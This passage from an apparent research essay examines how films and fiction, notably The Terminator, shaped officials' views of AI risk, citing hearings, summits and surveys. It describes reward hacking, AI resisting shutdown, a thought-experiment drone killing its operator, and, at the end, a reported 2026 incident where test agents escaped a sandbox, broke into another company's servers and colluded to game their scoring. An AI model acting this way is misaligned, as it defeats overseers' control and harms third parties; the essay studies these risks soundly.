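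It is harder to say how long the concern lasted. Lowe and colleagues brought eleven of their participants back a month later for group discussions. Several said the film had made them think, but one said that "the feelings fade" as people get on with their daily lives. Leiserowitz ran a third national survey after four months to look for lasting effects, but his later article doesn't include the results. He and Philip Solomon Hart also counted visits to six websites about global warming and found that traffic was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two of the sites didn't open pages about the film until its release date, so they missed the first week of interest.

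### Killer robots, dystopias and warnings about AI

The surveys about *The Day After Tomorrow* could not control who saw the film. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people a story or wording, so the groups should be similar beforehand.

Carpenter and Young tested whether science fiction explains opposition to autonomous weapons, using an experiment within a survey of 1,000 Americans that they published in 2018. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons, and the wording made no difference to their opinions. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, reported on the blog Duck of Minerva, the name also made no difference to support for a campaign to ban the weapons.

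Half of the 1,000 people said which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their opinions on the weapons. The other half gave their opinions first. Answering the film questions first had no significant effect on the group as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the heaviest viewers were even more opposed when the film questions came first. Carpenter and Young conclude that the films influence fans but have no measurable effect on everyone else.

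That may go too far. Reading a list of titles is a very weak substitute for watching a film, and most of the participants had presumably seen *The Terminator* or a similar film years before. The experiment shows that a reminder of science fiction has little effect on most people, but it can't show what their opinions would have been if the films had never been made. Carpenter and Young also didn't randomly assign people to be fans. Other American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favorable toward artificial intelligence and gene editing, so being a fan doesn't always go with fear of new technology.

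Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested the effects of dystopian stories in three experiments. The stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violence, could be justified. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common expectation that such stories make audiences trust the government less or feel powerless. Their result is an exception to the rule that the media don't change political attitudes, but it concerns how people may fight a bad government, not how likely they think a disaster is.

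A more recent study tested warnings about AI and used no fiction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction.

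This method ranks messages against each other and doesn't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Even the top-ranked message might have had no effect a day later, and the lowest might still have worried people. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation, so they needed to know which message to use. But they also claim that *The Day After* affected public opinion on nuclear weapons, and the 1983 surveys support that only if "opinion" means worry and attention.

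### What the studies leave out

These experiments and surveys tested films on students, cinemagoers and other members of the public, but never on officials. In the studies of *The Day After*, the young, the less educated and people with little political experience learned or changed the most, which suggests that a defense minister would change less. But a minister who does become curious can do more than a cinemagoer can, such as order a study.

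*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter's study of the campaign against killer robots, is the closest thing to a study of insiders. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Interviews can show how people who try to influence policy use science fiction, but not what they would have done without it.

Most of the studies also measured effects within hours, days or weeks. Reagan signed his directive on computer security fifteen months after he saw *WarGames*. If his interest had faded as fast as the public's interest in nuclear war did in 1983, it would have disappeared before the first working group met that August, unless his staff kept raising the question. A film may influence an official's decisions even if it holds his attention only long enough for him to start a process that continues without it.

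### Officials who expect the public to react

A film can influence officials who are not moved by it, because they expect it to move voters, much as spy stories influenced Haldane in 1909. In his White House memo on *The Day After*, Hopkins urged a response because he thought the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion".

Others expected this too. According to Hackett's *The Campaign Against 'Amerika'*, freeze activists prepared for a rush of new recruits, while conservatives attacked the film as helping Soviet propaganda. The surveys show that all of them were wrong about policy opinion, but Hopkins had drafted a presidential address and Shultz had answered the film on live television before anyone knew that.

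This indirect route therefore depends on a forecast. An official hears that millions of people will see a film, guesses how they will react and prepares a response before anyone has polled them. If a later survey finds no change in public opinion, the official guessed wrong, but the film may still have influenced the government.

Viewers' reactions to a film can also put pressure on officials, but Fiske reports that the 1983 film produced no flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress. People did call a toll-free number that an antinuclear group had advertised, mostly to ask for information. In Norwich, only 2.7 percent of viewers said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government.

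When officials respond to a forecast of public anger, the response is likely to be quick and shallow. They want a statement, a spokesman and a list of answers, which is what Hopkins proposed. They have little reason to start a ten-year program, since the anger may be gone in a month. If the public turns out to be calm, as it did in 1983, even the short-term pressure disappears.

### How to test officials directly

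Researchers could measure both routes in one experiment with officials who have some influence over risk policy, such as legislative staff, civil servants and emergency planners. All would receive the same short briefing on a danger that few of them work on. Half, chosen at random, would also watch a film about the danger, and the other half would watch an unrelated film of the same length. Within each group, a random half would then read a news report that millions of people had seen the film about the danger and were worried. Comparing the two film groups would measure the direct effect, and comparing officials who read the news report with those who didn't would measure the indirect one.

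The officials' later actions would be better evidence than their stated concern. After one month, and again after six, the researchers could let them choose two briefings from a list of ten dangers. They could also invite each official to send one question to an expert, which is roughly what Reagan did at his meeting in June 1983. If officials who had seen the film were less likely than the other officials to pick the danger it showed, that would be evidence of discrediting.

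The experiment would need about 800 officials, 400 who see the film and 400 who don't, to detect an effect as small as the one in Norwich, which was about 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb: the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the expected effect in standard deviations. The same 800 people would be enough to test the news report, because half of them would read it. Testing whether the film and the report strengthen each other would take more people.

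Recruiting 800 busy officials and keeping most of them for six months would be difficult. Those who agreed to take part might be unusually interested in films or disasters, and some would guess the study's purpose. Even so, the result would be more informative about government than another survey of students, and a few hundred local emergency planners would be a realistic start. With 100 officials in each group, the researchers could detect an effect of 0.4, about twice the size of the one in Norwich.

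## How The Terminator made AI risk easy to dismiss before 2023

Before 2023, many people who worried that advanced AI might escape human control thought *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels had made the danger harder to discuss. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covered the subject for Vox, said on a podcast in March 2021 that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. She said people pictured robots that hated humanity and had guns, and naturally found the idea ridiculous. The blogger skluug quotes her remarks in an essay that argues against them.

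Piper was describing how fiction can discredit a risk. Her claim has an obvious weakness, because advocates whom officials ignore would rather blame Hollywood than their own arguments. Transcripts and reports from London, Washington and Geneva, mostly from 2016 to 2018, better show how officials responded when the subject came up.

### What the films show

In the first film, a soldier from the future tells a waitress, Sarah Connor, how his world ended. The American military built a network of defense computers, called Skynet, and trusted it to run everything. It "got smart", decided that all people were a threat, and started a nuclear war. In the soldier's time, machines hunt the survivors. Skynet has sent a robot that looks human, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the resistance.

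*Terminator 2* (1991) gives a slightly different account of the war. Skynet takes over strategic defense on August 4, 1997, and learns faster and faster. On August 29 it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

These explanations take up only a few lines of dialogue. The journalist Matthew Yglesias writes in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that most people remember an android who gets into fights, and that fights fill most of the running time of both films.

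### How the researchers' argument compares

The researchers' argument starts with how hard it is to tell a machine what one wants. Programmers give an AI system a goal or a score to maximize, and it may find a method they didn't foresee. OpenAI published a small example in December 2016. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, not for finishing. The boat went around in circles hitting the same targets, caught fire, crashed into other boats, and scored about 20 percent more than human players.

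A badly specified goal would matter much more in a system that could make plans in the real world. Such a system could achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running, gained resources and stopped people from changing the goal. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because systems with very different goals would seek the same means. A system could therefore resist its operators without hating them or being conscious.

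| | The films | The researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| How the system gets power | The military gives it control of nuclear weapons | People give it control, or it acquires control |
| Why it turns on people | It sees them as a threat, or they try to switch it off | They could switch it off or interfere with its goal |
| Badly specified goal | Barely mentioned | The starting point |
| Self-awareness | The turning point | Not required |
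| Speed | War within weeks of going online | Disputed |
| Methods | Nuclear war, then armed robots | Whatever works, with humanoid robots an unlikely choice |
| Humanity's chances | Good enough for several sequels | Poor against a much more capable system |
| Remedy | Blow up the laboratory | Learn to build safe systems before building powerful ones |

*The Terminator* most closely matches the arguments about AI risk in Skynet's reason for attacking. Skluug checked the film's dialogue and found no hatred in it. Skynet attacks to protect itself, as instrumental convergence would predict. Yet in a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris dismissed the Terminator scenario as a "cartoon fear" of machines that turn malicious for no reason, and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that nobody serious was predicting that. Skluug suspects the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity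 to a plague.

The films are much less helpful on badly specified goals. Slow Boring treats Skynet as a system that was ordered to eliminate threats and applied the order too widely. This is a reasonable guess, but the dialogue it is based on doesn't include Skynet's orders. A viewer could learn from the films that a powerful machine might resist being switched off, but not how careful engineers might build such a machine by accident. An official is more likely to need convincing of the second point.

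Researchers also disagreed about what a disaster would look like, so no single film could match all their views. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", based on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later said he had also meant control of the military, which makes the scenario more like *The Terminator* than the headline suggests.

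### Parliament and "the 'Terminator' question"

On May 24, 2016, a committee of British MPs began an inquiry into AI by questioning four experts. In the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), Graham Stringer apologized before asking what he called "the 'Terminator' question", which was whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control as it does in the film.

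Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics center for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said he was all in favor of great films, but that going too far "down the sci-fi route" would distract from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, said that nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing during their lifetime. Stringer asked whether it might happen later, and observed that the panel wasn't ruling it out. Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils, replied that good regulation would prevent such scenarios.

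Another MP, Matt Warman, began his questions with "Setting aside the Skynet problem" and asked about unemployment. A third, Jim Dowd, referred to "the apocalyptic vision of Mr Stringer" and brought up *Star Trek*. Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, closed the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

This gentle mockery fits Piper's complaint quite well. But the film also gave Stringer a way to raise the subject, and he asked two follow-up questions after the joke. The discussion ended because four experts agreed that the danger was very remote.

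The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks. Blackwood said that some of the earlier questions had been "earthbound" and some had not, then asked Cotton-Barratt how close general-purpose AI was. Cotton-Barratt replied that, across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. If those experts were right, Jennings was wrong about lifetimes, since an MP aged 50 in 2016 would be 74 in 2040.

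Blackwood had been joking about the subject a few minutes earlier but responded seriously to the 10 percent probability from a survey, immediately repeating it to the other witness and then asking what legislators should do.

### What the Lords left out

The House of Lords Select Committee on AI held a larger inquiry in 2017, with 57 witnesses and 223 written submissions. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee said it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems, which perform specific tasks, unless it stated otherwise. It did so partly because there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, citing written evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge.

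The committee thought popular culture was "light-years away" from the reality of AI. Many researchers and other witnesses connected with the industry blamed Hollywood and the press for the public's fears, but their complaint was nearly the opposite of Piper's. They thought films made people take remote dangers such as superintelligence too seriously, and feared that AI would meet the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops met in the 1990s. *Scary Robots* likewise warns that exaggerated fears could lead to stifling regulation or keep people from using helpful systems.

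Both complaints could be right, since a film might frighten some voters and also make a minister reluctant to raise the subject. But some witnesses had an interest in the outcome, because companies that sell AI benefit when the public trusts it. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, put the ultimate responsibility on AI researchers and asked why they weren't working with the media to get better stories published.

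Peers debated the select committee's report on November 19, 2018. Lord Suri complained that films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series had encouraged people to see AI as the enemy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). In *The future of artificial intelligence*, which PoliticsHome published for the debate, the chairman wrote that the committee had "looked beyond" both forecasts of doom and unwavering optimism.

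The press was less interested in looking beyond killer robots. In a later debate, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Lord Holmes recalled that of all the lines the committee had offered journalists, they wanted something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee".

The committee largely set general AI aside with a definition near the beginning of the report. Nobody in the report mocks AI risk, and the definition probably mattered more than any joke would have. The report gives a technical reason for the choice, so a reader can't tell whether a dislike of science fiction also influenced it.

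### Washington in 2016

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016. The report acknowledged the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, and noted that this had long been a subject of science fiction and now worried some industry leaders. It did not ridicule these concerns, but concluded that they should have "little impact on current policy" because experts in the private sector thought general AI was at least decades away.

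Obama brought up *The Matrix* in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said his science advisers had told him machines of that kind were still a reasonably long way off. He had asked his national security team to worry less about machines taking over and more about hostile people using AI to break into important systems.

The Senate held its hearing on November 30. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Ted Cruz's office, describes it as the first in Congress to deal only with AI. The five witnesses included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Route Fifty (2016) reports that Cruz asked how concerned people should be about AI in general, then rephrased the question as "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Eric Horvitz of Microsoft answered that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood.

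Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) dismissed a remark at a Senate hearing on AI as a "limp Skynet joke" and named cybersecurity as the pressing concern. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016) covered the same sober hearing under a headline about "a World Run by Robots". *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), an account by CRA, an association of computing researchers, says the senators seemed particularly keen to remove barriers to innovation.

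Cruz's joke is poor evidence that he dismissed the danger, because he had made a similar one about Bruce Willis at the start of a 2013 hearing on asteroids, a danger he took seriously. Advocates of asteroid searches had telescopes and budgets to propose, whereas in 2016 the people worried about superintelligence had much less to propose to a senator who asked what to fund.

Some defense officials used *The Terminator* as a warning. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the question of how people could know what was in the "mind" of an armed machine (Reynolds, 2023). Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if those decisions are bad.

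Selva and Work used the film to talk about a danger they already took seriously. Work's question led toward an arms race, which is how Skynet comes to exist in the films. Reynolds objects that such talk also hides ordinary military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats from 87 countries attended the United Nations' first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Science-fiction references ran through the press coverage, according to Charli Carpenter's *The Skynet factor* in Good Authority. At the meeting, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Center for Security Policy opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favored autonomous weapons, accused the campaign for a ban of relying on "pathos" and "hype", Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva.

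Journalists and bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing, but the campaigners used it too. Carpenter's study of the campaign, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, cites two pieces from early 2014 by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

Carpenter also noticed science-fiction jokes that had little to do with ridicule. She describes them as a lubricant, because they calmed heated arguments and gave people who disagreed about serious matters something to laugh at together. A joke in the record of such a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the person who made it thought the subject was silly. She also doubted that films were the main reason people feared killer robots. On Duck of Minerva, she suggested that the image of a robot uprising had become so popular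 because people worried about the ethics of letting machines kill.

### Slaughterbots

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), he described meeting a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official told him "with a straight face" that he had asked experts about a Skynet-style takeover by autonomous weapons and they had ruled it out.

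Russell hadn't predicted one. He had argued that an attack with ten thousand remotely piloted drones needs thousands of people, because each drone needs a pilot. If the drones choose their own targets, a few people can launch as many as they can buy, and cheap, small weapons become weapons of mass destruction. Russell concluded that if such a senior official had misunderstood this, most other people probably had too, and he decided to make a film.

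In *Slaughterbots*, a film just under eight minutes long, a chief executive shows off a drone on stage that fits in his hand, recognizes faces and carries a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers later use swarms of the drones to kill senators and students. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, paid for the film. CHAI, Stuart Russell's research center, gives the release date as November 12, 2017, in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017). Russell and the institute showed the film in Geneva that week, during a new round of talks.

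*Slaughterbots* was an attempt to replace the Terminator with another fictional image. It has no self-aware computer or humanoid robot, and Russell thought a good team could build its weapon in less than two years with a wartime effort. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, still reassured people about the Terminator scenario, saying that "the robots are not taking over the world," according to Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists*.

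The sharpest critic was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for massacres or that terrorists could get them in large numbers, and he thought someone would probably develop a defense. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, though he admitted that some relevant work was secret. Scharre's objection resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence, because the film shows one outcome in convincing detail.

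In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, Wright acknowledged the charge of scaremongering but defended the film as a wake-up call. It had more than two million views by late December. Evidence that it influenced the diplomats is much harder to find. Common Dreams (2017) reports that the talks ended with a call for further discussion, which Russell considered a small victory because any country could have blocked it. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

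The film didn't bring about the meeting, either. In May 2016, eighteen months before the film's release, a campaigner told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he expected a formal group of government experts to take up the issue the following year.

### From resemblance to dismissal

The official who answered Russell is the clearest example of how a film can discredit an argument. He heard a warning, matched it to a famous story, checked the story and found it false. He even did what Reagan did after *WarGames*, which was to ask people who knew. But in Kaplan's account, Reagan's staff looked past the teenage hacker to the real weakness in government computers. The Pentagon official's experts seem to have answered the question about Skynet and stopped there. (The story is Russell's recollection, and he didn't name the official.)

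The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the implausible parts of *The Terminator*, so they are not a reason to dismiss it. Time travel is impossible and an army of metal skeletons is unlikely, but neither fact affects whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off. A danger also doesn't become less likely because a film has depicted it.

A listener might have a better reason for doubt, which is that the speaker seems to have got their belief from a film rather than from research. That is a sensible reason to doubt a stranger, but it was a poor reason to discount Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

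AI risk's resemblance to The Terminator can also discourage people from speaking about it. skluug suspects that most advocates who rejected the comparison did so because they knew people found the film silly and didn't want to look silly themselves, not because they objected to details of the plot. Stringer, an experienced MP with little to lose, apologized before mentioning the film. A junior adviser might have kept quiet, and a transcript wouldn't show that.

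Pictures of the Terminator link AI risk to the film before anyone reads the article. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on every side of the debate were annoyed with journalists who "insist on putting a picture of the Terminator" on every article. Journalists had a commercial reason, as Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the House of Lords Select Committee on AI that a headline with robots or AI in it would get twice as many clicks. How much harm the pictures did is uncertain. Carpenter and Young found in an experiment that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no difference to people's opinions, but they tested the phrase on the public and did not test how pictures affect officials.

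### The case for the comparison

When Yglesias asked on the podcast whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real, Piper told him that AI risk didn't look much like the film. She thought Philip Morris was a better comparison. That comparison has the advantage of using a real company, and it suggests an organization that pursues its goal of selling cigarettes at the expense of its customers' lives, without hating them.

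skluug would have answered Yglesias with a yes. The essay reduces the case for concern to two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. An advocate who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will leave the audience confused or suspicious. On this view, people find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, so changing the comparison won't help.

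Yglesias writes in Slow Boring that most people won't read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he admits to having skimmed, but they have seen *The Terminator*. He suggests that AI safety researchers who are asked whether their concern is like the film should answer "Basically!" and then explain that they worry about Skynet's decision to attack humanity, not about androids with shotguns. He also likes the third film, in which destroying the laboratory only delayed Skynet. Rival militaries would still want such a system, so the only real solution would be to learn how to build a safe one.

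Skluug's readers reasonably objected that a busy official decides within a minute whether an idea deserves more attention, and may never hear the explanation that follows "Basically!" Policy specialists and engineers also tend to pride themselves on being practical, so the comparison may work worst on them. Piper's advice seems better for a meeting with a civil servant, and Yglesias's for a conversation with a voter, though neither had tested their advice.

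The history of asteroid searches supports the defenders less than they hoped. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention just as the searches were gaining backing. But NASA had set its search target before either film came out. Yglesias himself wasn't sure that public awareness of AI risk mattered much.

### State of Fear

Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, wrote the novel *State of Fear* to make people doubt warnings about climate change, whereas James Cameron did not make *The Terminator* to embarrass AI researchers. Crichton's novel came out in December 2004, seven months after *The Day After Tomorrow* reached cinemas. In it, environmental extremists secretly arrange natural disasters, including a tsunami, to frighten the public into believing in abrupt climate change.

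Crichton added graphs, footnotes to real scientific papers and a long bibliography. In an author's message, he accepted that the world was warming and that people were probably part of the cause. But he thought governments shouldn't make expensive decisions until climate models had predicted temperatures correctly for ten years.

The footnotes made the book look like research, but it used the research selectively. A character claims that NASA scientist James Hansen overestimated future warming by 300 percent in his 1988 testimony to Congress. Hansen presented three scenarios, and the claim relies on the highest, which he didn't consider the most likely.

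Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma suggested in 2003 that man-made global warming might be "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". As chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he called Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* required reading and invited Crichton to testify on September 28, 2005. Crichton, who trained as a doctor, compared climate research unfavorably with drug trials and argued that independent teams should check its results. Democrats on the committee, including Barbara Boxer and Hillary Clinton, objected to giving a novelist's views such weight.

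In *Rebel-in-Chief* (2006), the journalist Fred Barnes writes that President George W. Bush had read the book too. According to Barnes, Bush's adviser Karl Rove arranged a meeting with Crichton in early 2005, and the two men talked for an hour and were "in near-total agreement". No one has traced any of Bush's decisions to the novel. He had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty, in March 2001, and in July 2005 he said in Denmark that greenhouse gases from human activity were contributing to warming. The novel may have done little more than give politicians who already had doubts a famous witness.

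*The Terminator* may make a danger seem absurd, whereas Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* gives readers a reason to distrust the people who warn of a danger, even if they find it plausible. Kevin Hopkins had tried something similar in 1983, when he rewrote the plot of *The Day After* to blame supporters of a nuclear freeze. Such a counter-story needs a sponsor in office to reach a hearing, so it leaves invitations and transcripts, which are much easier to study than an adviser's embarrassment.

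### Would officials have neglected AI risk anyway?

Officials largely ignored the danger of AI before *The Terminator* came out in 1984. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that people would need to keep a machine more intelligent than themselves under control, and found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". According to the House of Lords Select Committee on AI, an official British inquiry into AI research in 1973 doubted that general-purpose AI would be technically possible in the twentieth century, if at all.

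These doubts were still reasonable in 2016, when the best demonstrations of badly specified goals came from programs like the one that played the boat game. The White House thought general AI was decades away, and Jennings told MPs not to expect it in their lifetimes. A minister given this advice had good reason to work on something else, regardless of which films he had seen.

There were also few people calling attention to the danger. Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he knew of only three academic centers in the world that studied it, all in Britain. When Blackwood asked him what legislators should do, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions. He advised them only to write rules that would still work if AI became far more powerful. In Kingdon's terms, even a sympathetic politician would have had no proposal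 ready to adopt.

The history of other dangers suggests that officials can neglect a risk without ridicule, and that ridicule doesn't always lead to neglect. Nobody laughed at *Contagion*, yet for nine years after its release Britain had no plan for a vaccine against an unknown virus. The asteroid threat did draw laughter, but astronomers could count asteroids and point to craters, and Congress eventually paid for the search.

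Officials began to talk about AI risk much more in 2023, when *The Terminator* was as famous as ever, so the film alone can't have stopped them from taking the danger seriously once AI had changed. It could still have delayed them by a few years, mostly by making advisers reluctant to raise the subject. The best evidence of a delay would be briefing papers from before 2023 in which someone cut a passage on AI risk because it sounded like science fiction.

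## Fiction in official statements on AI since 2023

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, where Reagan had seen *WarGames* forty years earlier. The villain in the *Mission: Impossible* film is a rogue AI called the Entity. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and some headlines connected the two events. But he had already spent months hearing about AI from scientists, company executives and his own staff. Other officials have since had similar evidence to compare with the films, so their statements can help show whether the old imagery still makes the danger look silly.

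### Biden and the Entity

The story comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Reed as saying that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the movie, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was there and spoke within months, so this is good evidence that Biden saw the film and reacted to it. But his remark suggests that Biden was already worried, and it doesn't connect the film with anything in the order.

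Reed said Biden had also been alarmed by seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing software that can fake a whole conversation from only three seconds of someone's voice. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to make labeling AI content a priority.

By their account, Biden's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. In June, Biden told a group of campaigners in San Francisco to "take as long as you need". The film didn't open in American theaters until July 12. Nine days later, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, which it must have started negotiating before the film opened.

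Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. This requirement is the part of the order closest to the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Other parts covered harms to privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, which labor and civil rights groups had pressed officials to address. At the signing, Biden explained the concern about voice cloning by describing how he had listened to a fake recording of himself and wondered when he had said that. The film could also be linked to this concern, because the Entity imitates a character's voice, but Biden's own experience is a simpler explanation.

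Kilander's headline, *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night* (2023), is a fair, if generous, reading of Reed's remark. Reed didn't make the much stronger claim that the film inspired the order, and the meetings explain the order without the film. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### "The Terminator scenario" at Bletchley Park

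Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told Times Radio on the second day that losing control of AI was the risk that concerned her most. She called it "much more hypothetical" than the others, but thought it would have the gravest consequences. The Independent's *'Terminator-style' loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says* reports that the interviewer then suggested this was the "Terminator scenario". She replied that it was "one potential area where it could lead", with several stages before that.

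Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was asked much the same question that day. He said it was important not to be alarmist, because people in the industry disagreed, but he thought there was a case that AI might pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war".

In 2016, an MP apologized to a parliamentary committee before asking about *The Terminator*, and the experts turned the discussion back to jobs and growth. When journalists asked about the film in 2023, ministers answered the question. The film brought up the subject both times but did not determine the response.

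The main change was in the experts' advice. At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak's comparison used the same two dangers. Vox's *Why a military AI-enabled drone went rogue in a simulation* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Another signatory was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who in 2016 had answered Senator Cruz's question about Skynet by complaining of hyperbole.

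Newspapers still added references to *The Terminator*. *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems* (McElroy, 2023) reports Sunak's comparison accurately in the body of the article, but its headline turns his remark about the size of a risk into a warning he didn't give, that AI would get into nuclear systems, which is roughly what happens in the film.

Officials can also make up their own stories. The Vox article begins with Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his story, the drone killed its operator when he told it not to fire. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, not a simulation the Air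 Force had run. It illustrates a badly specified goal much better than *The Terminator* does, but unlike the film, it was mistaken for a real test result for a day or two.

### A story presented as a forecast

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AI might do its own research and overtake people. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario involves an invented American company and a Chinese rival that steals its technology, and it has two endings. In one, the companies and governments keep racing and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the Americans slow down in time to keep control.

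*AI 2027* tries to be both a story and a forecast, although Yudkowsky argued that a story can't be a forecast. The story follows a single course of events until it splits, and separate papers explain the estimates behind it and their uncertainty. Some of the authors expected events to take longer than they do in the story. A busy official is more likely to remember the story than the papers, even though the story is less reliable.

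Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario *AI 2027* by May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome. Vance said he was worried about the kind of thing it described. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if the United States did.

Vance volunteered all this within seven weeks of publication, which is good evidence that he read the scenario and took it seriously, but not evidence of a change in policy. In February, before *AI 2027* came out, he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration's plan for AI that July was about winning a race. In *AI 2027*, the race with China causes the disaster, while Vance thought the same race might make stopping impossible. He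 probably held that view before he read the scenario, much as Reagan already believed in deterrence when he watched *The Day After*.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article published by WTOP News, explains the nickname July 22 got when the news spread. It says that James Cameron's Skynet now "looks more like a forecast", but concedes that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. It also mentions *Aliens*, *Jurassic Park* and *2001*.

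The break-in had little in common with the film's war. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scoring them. Their behavior resembled that of the boat that went around in circles collecting points, except that the agents pursued their score on another company's computers.

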